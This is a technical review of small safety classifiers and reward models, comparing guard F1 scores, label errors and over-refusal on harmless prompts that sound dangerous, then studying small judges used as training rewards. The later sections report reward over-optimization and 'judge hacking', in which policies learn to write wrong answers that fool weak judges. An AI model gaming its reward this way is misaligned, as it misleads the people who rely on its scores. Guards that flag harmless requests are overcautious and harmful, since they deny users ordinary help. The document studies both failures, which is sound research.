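Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a computer program. One answer gives the command, and another is a refusal to help with killing. A guard should label the question and both answers safe, because none of them can hurt anyone. A reward model has to score the helpful answer above the refusal. If the user had asked how to kill a neighbour, the reward model would have to score the refusal higher.

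The safety slice of RewardBench tests both kinds of error:

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer, questions a responsible model should decline | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 154 | Refusal |
| XSTest, harmless questions that sound harmful | 250 | Helpful answer |

A judge that is too cautious fails on the last subset, and one that is too permissive fails on the other four. A guard model that only labels harm can't penalise an unnecessary refusal, because the refusal is harmless.

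### F1 scores

Most guard tests report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 also depends on how many of the test's texts are harmful. If that share is $h$, and the guard flags a share $f$ of the harmless texts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2hR}{h(1+R)+(1-h)f}$$

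F1 scores from different tests are not comparable, because F1 depends on the share of texts that are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90 when half the texts are harmful, but 47 when only 5% are. On a test with no harmless texts, a guard that flagged everything would score 100.

### Four small guards

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 300 million parameters, released in May 2026. The encoder receives its categories as text, in the same input as the prompt or answer it labels. The input names a task, such as prompt safety, and lists the possible labels with a special marker before each. Other tasks can follow, such as classifying harm into 14 categories, and the text to label comes last.

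An encoder reads in both directions, so its representation of each marker can contain information from both the label and the text. A small network turns each representation into a score. For tasks with one right label, the scores become probabilities as in the Bradley-Terry formula. For harm categories, each label gets its own probability, so a text can belong to several categories.

GLiGuard handles all the tasks in one pass. On a short text it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. GLiGuard's small size explains only part of the difference. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was barely faster than the larger version, at 421 milliseconds, while a 27-billion-parameter guard that writes a single word took 85.

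The other three guards are decoders or include one:

- *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), published by Alibaba in January, has versions with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The first token is the verdict, and an explanation can follow. The small version learned by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the larger model's outputs.
- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), published in July, has versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and labels only prompts. Its training data match harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that only the intent differs.
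- Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, published in August, distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into classifiers of 4 million to 0.5 billion parameters. They run on ordinary processors, without a graphics card.

The table compares each small guard with a larger one on the same tests.

| Small guard | Parameters | Test | F1 | Larger guard | F1 |
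|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Five prompt sets | 87.7 | PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion | 89.4 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Four answer sets | 82.7 | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 84.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | Ten prompt sets | 82.5 | YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 82.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | Seven answer sets | 84.8 | YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 85.7 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | Seven prompt sets | 90.9 | HaloGuard, 4 billion | 92.1 |
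| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | The same seven prompt sets | 84.7 | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 86.2 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | Seven harm categories | 50.3 | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 55.6 |

In the first three families that come in several sizes, the larger version scores only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher. The smallest HaloGuard scores 6.2 points higher than the smallest Qwen3Guard on the same tests, though the two are about the same size. Training seems to matter more than size here. The WorldPM models also had similar safety scores at 7 and 72 billion parameters.

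However, HaloGuard leads partly because its developers modelled some training prompts on the training portions of several benchmarks, including ToxicChat and WildGuard. Its largest leads over the best competing guard are on those two, at 7.9 and 7.0 points.

Two of the five prompt sets in GLiGuard's average, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. On the other three sets, GLiGuard averages 80.6, PolyGuard-Qwen 82.8 and the 8-billion-parameter NemoGuard 83.1.

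GLiGuard's average on answers depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where it scores 84.5 and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scores 64.2. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports 92.6 for WildGuard on a test of the same name, so the two evaluations must differ in data or scoring. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1 on answers and WildGuard averages 88.5.

### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can make guards look worse than they are and hide differences between them. Zaratiana and colleagues found one benchmark prompt, "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", labeled safe, and another, about how to "wipe out the competition", labeled unsafe.

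HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent failures and attributed 51.5% of them to errors in the benchmark. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, but that only 3% of the apparent false alarms were harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless. Correcting these labels raised the F1 of the 0.8-billion-parameter model from 90.9 to 95.3 and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 92.1 to 95.9.

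The corrected scores are probably too high. The developers applied their own safety rules, and they reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the label. Cases where both were wrong still count as successes, so this kind of correction can hardly lower a score. Noisy labels are still a good reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points.

### From harm labels to refusals

A developer could use a prompt guard to judge refusals by a simple rule, preferring the refusal if the guard flags the prompt and the helpful answer otherwise. With recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the expected accuracy on RewardBench's 740 safety pairs is

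$$a = \frac{490R + 250(1-f)}{740}$$

This estimate assumes that each pair has one refusal and one helpful answer, and that the guard's error rates are the same on these prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model catches 90.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones, which gives an estimate of 92%. The 0.5-billion-parameter classifier from Cruz Filho and colleagues catches 70.8% of harmful prompts and flags 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives 79%. For comparison, TinyRM's large specialist scored 89.3%.

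The real figures would probably be lower, because RewardBench's harmless prompts all come from XSTest and are written to sound dangerous. HaloGuard might be an exception, since its training data included XSTest material.

The rule also fails when the best answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance. A user who asks about a dangerous drug combination may need a warning and some safe information. YuFeng-XGuard's developers generated training examples of such answers and tested the guard on S-Eval 2.0, which measures whether guards let constructive answers through. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 78.1 on answers and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.8, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 66.3 at best. The project that produced S-Eval 2.0 also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's risk categories and much of its training data, which probably gave YuFeng-XGuard an advantage.

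### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

Published results for Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard allow comparisons across model sizes of over-refusal, the tendency to treat harmless requests as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for cases where policies differ. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The table gives F1 scores from *YuFeng-XGuard*.

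| Test and guard | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts, Qwen3Guard loose | 84.6 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| XSTest prompts, Qwen3Guard strict | 85.7 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| XSTest prompts, YuFeng-XGuard | 91.6 | | 94.4 |
| XSTest answers, Qwen3Guard loose | 80.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| XSTest answers, Qwen3Guard strict | 76.1 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| XSTest answers, YuFeng-XGuard | 79.7 | | 88.8 |
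| Over-refusal benchmark, Qwen3Guard loose | 12.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Over-refusal benchmark, Qwen3Guard strict | 8.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Over-refusal benchmark, YuFeng-XGuard | 41.8 | | 41.9 |

On XSTest answers, the 8-billion-parameter guards lead the smallest by 6 to 9 points. Averaged over all seven answer sets, their lead is only 0.9 to 2.5 points, so the averages greatly understate the loss on this kind of case. XSTest is small, so each gap is imprecise, but the larger guards lead in every comparison.

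GLiGuard shows the same weakness. Its training prompts and answers come from WildGuardTrain, the dataset also used to train the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, so their training data is unusually similar. Their average scores are close, but on XSTest answers GLiGuard scores 74.3 and WildGuard scores 94.7. The difference in architecture may contribute to this gap. PolyGuard-Qwen, which also has 7 billion parameters, scored only 63.4 in the same comparison, so a large guard can also do badly on XSTest answers.

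On the over-refusal benchmark, by contrast, YuFeng-XGuard scores almost the same at both sizes, and far above every Qwen3Guard. Low scores on this test may partly reflect a small share of harmful prompts, as the F1 formula implies, but that share is the same for every guard. A model's training evidently matters more here than its size.

GLiGuard's mistakes suggest that it often reacts to individual words. It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate. The 400-million-parameter classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained had the same weakness.

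Cruz Filho and colleagues compared the distilled classifiers with a baseline that only counts words and short strings of letters, which helps separate word recognition from finer judgment. They measured how well each model named the kind of harm on AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and how often it flagged 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones.

| Model | Parameters | F1 on harm categories | Harmless prompts flagged |
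|---|---|---|---|
| Word and letter counts | | 52.9 | 25.2% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 49.9 | 20.7% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 50.0 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 50.3 | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 54.5 | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 55.6 | 4.8% |

A word-counting classifier identified the type of harm better than all three distilled language models, though the differences are within sampling error. But vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a dangerous-sounding request is harmless. The classifier did worst of all the methods on harmless prompts, raising more than six times as many false alarms as the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

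A guard can also reduce false alarms simply by flagging less. DistilBERT caught 77.1% of harmful prompts, the 0.5-billion-parameter model 70.8% and the teacher 73.6%. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The distance is 2.0 for DistilBERT and 2.3 for both the 0.5-billion-parameter model and its teacher. The larger student therefore separates the two kinds of prompt better than DistilBERT, and about as well as a model 16 times its size. The students also differ in architecture and pretraining, so size may not be the reason.

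On a desktop processor, DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt and the 0.5-billion-parameter model took about 128. DistilBERT raised more false alarms than the larger model. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needed compression to reach its speed, which lowered its F1 on harm categories from 50.3 to 46.7.

### Reward models and refusals

Reward models gain more from size than guards do. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters cut failures on RewardBench 2's safety subset by about 60%. The same increase in size raised Qwen3Guard's F1 only from 84.7 to 86.2, which closed about 10% of the gap to a perfect score. The measures differ, and label errors limit how far a guard's score can rise, but the contrast fits the idea that judging a refusal takes more capacity than spotting harmful text.

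More parameters don't guarantee good safety judgments, though. On a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, reward models with 8 billion parameters scored only 54% to 57% on refusals. Reward models of that size can score above 90% on RewardBench's safety slice, so a likelier explanation than too few parameters is that their training data consist mostly of single chat answers. Whether an agent should stop can depend on what it has already done or found, as well as on the user's request.

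### Fine-grained categories and borderline cases

Different countries and companies prohibit different things, and a guard can recognise that a text is sensitive but misjudge whether a particular policy allows it. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51,745 Chinese prompts in 31 categories based on Chinese regulations. One group of categories, "violations of core socialist values", ranges from terrorism and pornography to damaging the national image.

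| Qwen3Guard | Core-values group, strict | Core-values group, loose | All categories, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 76.4 | 49.1 | 74.0 |
| 4 billion | 77.2 | 44.7 | 76.3 |
| 8 billion | 78.7 | 44.1 | 77.4 |

Changing the threshold lowers the smallest model's F1 by 27 points in this group. If its precision were 90% in both modes, recall would fall from 66% to 34%, and about a third of the harmful prompts would carry the "controversial" label. Because the model marks these prompts as questionable, its score in loose mode understates what it can detect.

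The drop persists in larger models, at 32 points with 4 billion parameters and 35 with 8 billion. The best threshold depends on whose policy the labels follow, so strict mode isn't always better. On two English tests in *YuFeng-XGuard*, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, strict mode lowered the smallest Qwen3Guard's F1 by 18 and 12 points, but on S-Eval it raised F1 by 10.5 points.

Training on the right policy helps much more. Yu and colleagues trained their own guards on 405,007 examples and then added harder rewritten ones:

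| CHILLGuard | First training set | With harder examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 89.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter guard scored 5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The harder examples also helped the smallest model most, narrowing its gap to the 8-billion-parameter one from 15 points to 7. Size still mattered, but mostly below 4 billion parameters.

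These results favour CHILLGuard, because its training and test data come from the same process, in which language models voted on the labels. The smallest CHILLGuard has 1.7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a model below one billion could learn all 31 categories equally well.

Some categories are hard for models of every size. In the tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter teacher and the 0.5-billion-parameter student both had an F1 of only about 42 on harmful medical, legal or financial advice. They attribute this to the category itself, which overlaps with both harmless advice and instructions for crimes. The teacher's low score supports this explanation, but the student's adds little evidence because it learned from the teacher's labels and would have copied its mistakes. The two smallest encoders scored only 29 and 31, so capacity may also matter,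 although the test had only 76 examples.

### Other languages

The gap between small and large guards is often wider outside English. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard averages 79.3 on multilingual prompts with 0.6 billion parameters and 85.7 with 8 billion, a gain of 6.4 points. On the ten general prompt sets, the gain is only 2.1 points. The larger YuFeng-XGuard model scores 3.1 points higher than the smaller one on multilingual prompts and 0.3 points higher on the general ones. Smaller models may store fewer of the words and expressions that matter, particularly in languages that are rare in their training data.

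*HaloGuard 1.0* breaks down both kinds of error by language group:

| Languages | Harmless flagged, 0.8 billion | Harmless flagged, 4 billion | Harmful missed, 0.8 billion | Harmful missed, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
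| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The small model flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The larger model, which is five times larger, raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful prompts, which suggests that it mainly flags fewer prompts overall. By the bell-curve measure, it is almost no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The distance between the two groups stays at about 1.1 standard deviations in the Indic languages and rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 in the Southeast Asian ones.

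The developers' own figures contradict their explanation for the problem, which is that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard does much better. The amount of data per language is also similar across most groups. More plausible causes are poor translations or a base model that is weak in Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

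### Changed policies

A guard that follows written rules could adapt to a new policy without further training. To teach this skill, YuFeng-XGuard's developers generated examples in which a new rule bans something the guard would normally allow, or permits something it would normally block. Only the 8-billion-parameter version received this training.

On a test with new rules for an online shop, YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 of 91. The general-purpose Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 49 when it answered directly and 92 when it reasoned first. On rules that widened or narrowed an existing category, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell to 75. Its precision was 65%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that reasoned first scored 77. The developers did not test their 0.6-billion-parameter version on these changed categories, but it would probably have trouble with them too,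 since much larger models did.

Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on a fixed set of categories, shuffling the labels and leaving some out at random. This prepares it for different selections of those categories. GLiGuard reads its categories as text, so a user could give it new ones, but the paper leaves other policies to future work.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each category in YuFeng-XGuard, HaloGuard or the distilled classifiers. The threshold changes how readily the guard flags a kind of harm, but not what the category covers. Retraining may be the most practical way to change that definition, and small models take less time to train. With the same data and hardware, training took 8 hours for the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard and 31 hours for the 4-billion-parameter one.

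## Small judges as the reward in training

A fixed test measures a judge on answers that other models have written. Training a policy against the judge shifts the policy's answers towards whatever the judge scores highly, including bad answers. A scoring mistake that is rare in the test can become common on the policy's answers, and then the test score no longer describes how the judge performs.

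Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's answers is wrong in a way that makes the judge score it above every right answer. On a test of random pairs, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by only a point or two. In best-of-N sampling, the judge will pick such an answer whenever the set contains one, which happens 4% of the time with four answers and 92% of the time with 256. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it also makes the policy produce such answers more often.

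Small size seems to hurt a judge's performance more when it supplies the reward in training than on fixed tests. In the one mathematics experiment with a judge below one billion parameters, the judge ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers and the policy got worse at mathematics. In creative writing, larger judges trained better policies even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But judges of similar size differed widely, and when guard models supplied the reward, the loss of helpfulness did not rise or fall consistently with their size.

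### Over-optimization

Over-optimization also occurs in training, where a policy's reward can keep rising while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this depends on the size of the reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

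To measure how far a policy had moved, they used its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The two methods have separate values of both.

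In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. A modestly more robust judge, meaning one with a lower $\beta$, can therefore be used for much more training before the gain starts to fall. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20.1, and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

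One value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size in reinforcement learning, so $\beta$ carried the whole effect of size. It fell smoothly as the proxies grew, with no break at one billion parameters. (The researchers left out two proxies below 3 million parameters, which scored close to chance.)

Random error alone would not make quality fall. If a judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

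$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality has twice the variance of the noise in the judge's scores, two-thirds of the gain in score is a real gain in quality, however hard the policy optimizes. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

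More data also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs resist optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, better data could make small judges more robust as well as more accurate. But all the proxies came from one model family and learned from one gold model.

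### A 0.6-billion-parameter judge on grade-school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for which a program can check the policy's answers without a judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively.

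The judges were general-purpose models with no training as judges. Each one was given a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No". The judges did not reason before answering, and their weights stayed fixed.

In each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) favoured the answers that scored above the average for their problem. If all eight answers are wrong, a reward for correctness gives them equal scores and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge still scores some higher than others, so the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge scores highly. About 22% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were right at the start, which implies that at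 least 14% of its groups of eight contained no right answer.

Wang describes a judge's initial ability by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers can belong to different problems. Wang then set an acceptance threshold for each combination of judge and policy so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers above that threshold, and the fooled fraction is

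$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. A value of 0 means that the judge accepts no larger a share of wrong answers than before, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the rate rose from 0.547 to 0.99, so $h$ was 0.443/0.453, or 0.98.

The table gives all 12 combinations. "Later" means steps 101 to 150, and policy accuracy is on the held-out problems.

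| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Later | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy at start | At step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 0.98 | 61% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 0.97 | 61% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 0.80 | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 0.65 | 61% | 59% |
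| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 0.41 | 61% | 61% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 33% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 33% | 30% |
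| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% | 33% |

The smallest judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 18 steps, or some 1,150 graded answers, and 0.5 after about 30. With the same policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge took about 45 and 90 steps to reach those levels. Its fooled fraction also levelled off much lower, and the policy's accuracy stayed where it had started.

No combination clearly improved held-out accuracy, so the results differ from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training mostly taught the policies to write more answers like these.

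The policies could fool the judges with ordinary mistakes, without odd strings or padding. Wang classified 220 accepted answers from the first 11 combinations. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. One answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was right until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Wrong answers that fooled the judges were no longer than those that didn't, apart from a negligible difference with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge. Training a judge to ignore length or formatting would probably have done little to stop this. The smallest judge also accepted 97% of wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit, so it was hardly checking whether solutions were finished.

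The same 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 58.5% of the held-out problems itself, almost as many as the policy. Its one-word verdicts evidently did not use all of the model's ability on these problems. Having a judge give its own answer before grading might draw on that ability, but Wang did not test this defence.

### Training with correct answers as the reward

To check whether the training recipe was the reason accuracy stayed flat under a judge, Wang repeated the recipe with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then tested the policies on 500 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for this policy's lack of improvement when they supplied the reward.

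The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so the recipe may teach it little under any reward. This possibility weakens any conclusion from its flat accuracy under the largest judges. It does not explain the policy's collapse under the weakest judges, because with correct answers as the reward, the policy still solved 32% of the 200 held-out problems at step 150, compared with 2% under the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

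A developer who watches only training accuracy could easily miss the problem. Under the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct training answers rose from 50% to 63% in the first 40 steps, while accuracy on held-out problems never rose more than 0.3 points above its starting value on average. The policy samples at random from its probable next words during training, but always takes the most probable one in the held-out test. In every case Wang checked where training accuracy rose, most of the early improvement came from samples moving closer to the policy's most probable answers. The same happened when the reward was based on correct answers instead of a judge, so an early rise in training accuracy is weak evidence that a judge is working.

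### Size, base model and initial accuracy

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction, although the evidence for OLMo is borderline. The pattern is weaker across families. With the smaller policy, the fooled fraction for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

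AUC was a better guide to the fooled fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because many combinations share a judge or a policy. The smallest judge is a partial exception. Its AUC on a fixed set of answers was almost the same as that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge with the same policy, but its fooled fraction in training was 0.98, compared with 0.80.

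Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the policy matters more than its absolute ability. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge is 4.9 times the size of the larger one. If the lead decided the outcome, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

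The evidence on judges below one billion parameters comes from one model and four runs. That judge belongs to a newer Qwen generation than the policy and uses a different prompt format, so its failure may have causes other than its small size. Wang's first choice of judge was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but its AUC of 0.58 was below the experiment's minimum of 0.60. The study also covers only one task, one prompt and policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Most important for TinyRM and similar models, training a judge on preference pairs could raise both its AUC and its resistance.

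Other work gives the general pattern some support. Wang cites a finding from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that weakening a fixed judge speeds up hacking. When that study cut the policy's training set to 20% of its prompts, reward on those prompts rose faster, but accuracy on held-out prompts was worse. This result suggests that a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could have an outsized effect, because the policy carries the trick over to other prompts.

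### Creative writing with judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Where no program can check the answers, researchers need another standard. The creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues uses the 32-billion-parameter judge that also labelled the training pairs for the smaller judges. This judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but its ratings of stories by heavily trained policies have not been checked against readers' votes.

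In the main comparison of judge sizes, the policy had 4 billion parameters. Each judge compared two of the policy's stories and picked one, and training made that story more likely and the other less likely. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy's rating, averaged over its five best snapshots, was 1,467 Elo with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy.

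The gain of about 136 Elo per doubling of judge size comes from a curve fitted to all the runs, and the gains from one size to the next are uneven. Taken at face value, the curve implies a gap of about 370 Elo between policies trained with judges of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so the policy trained with the larger judge would win about 89% of comparisons between them. Each configuration had one run, and the same large judge both selected the best snapshots and rated them, so this is a rough summary of one experiment. For judges that reasoned before judging, the slope was 116 Elo per doubling, and the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

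### Judges that reason before the verdict

A small generative judge might make up for its few layers by writing out its reasoning. On the fixed test, judges that reasoned first agreed with the 32-billion-parameter judge more often than those that only answered, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In training, the order usually reversed, with answer-only judges producing better policies than reasoning judges of the same size. The next table shows the gap between the best policy snapshots from each.

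| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges lead in seven of eight cases, and the interval excludes zero in five. The result for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge is unclear. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, and repeating the training could change the gaps by more.

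Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 Elo on average, compared with 60 for other policies. In one experiment with a policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the large judge fell from 803 to 501. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it less useful as a reward, even when its test score improved. One version that scored 79.2% on the fixed test trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%.

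Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned directly from the correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the final verdict without checking the steps. The large judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to an even split. Stories could also get high ratings without being varied. With 4-billion-parameter models in both roles, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot had the same opening line.

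Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that the model gpt-oss-120b gave to answers on a wide range of tasks. Judges that scored answers without reasoning first led to over-optimization, even with 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge received very high ratings from gpt-oss-120b. The two kinds of judge had performed much more similarly on a fixed test.

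The difference in training may explain much of the conflict. The reasoning judges in this study first learned to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, and Liu and colleagues found that step essential. The reasoning judges for creative writing had no reasoning to imitate, because the large judge in that work wrote none.

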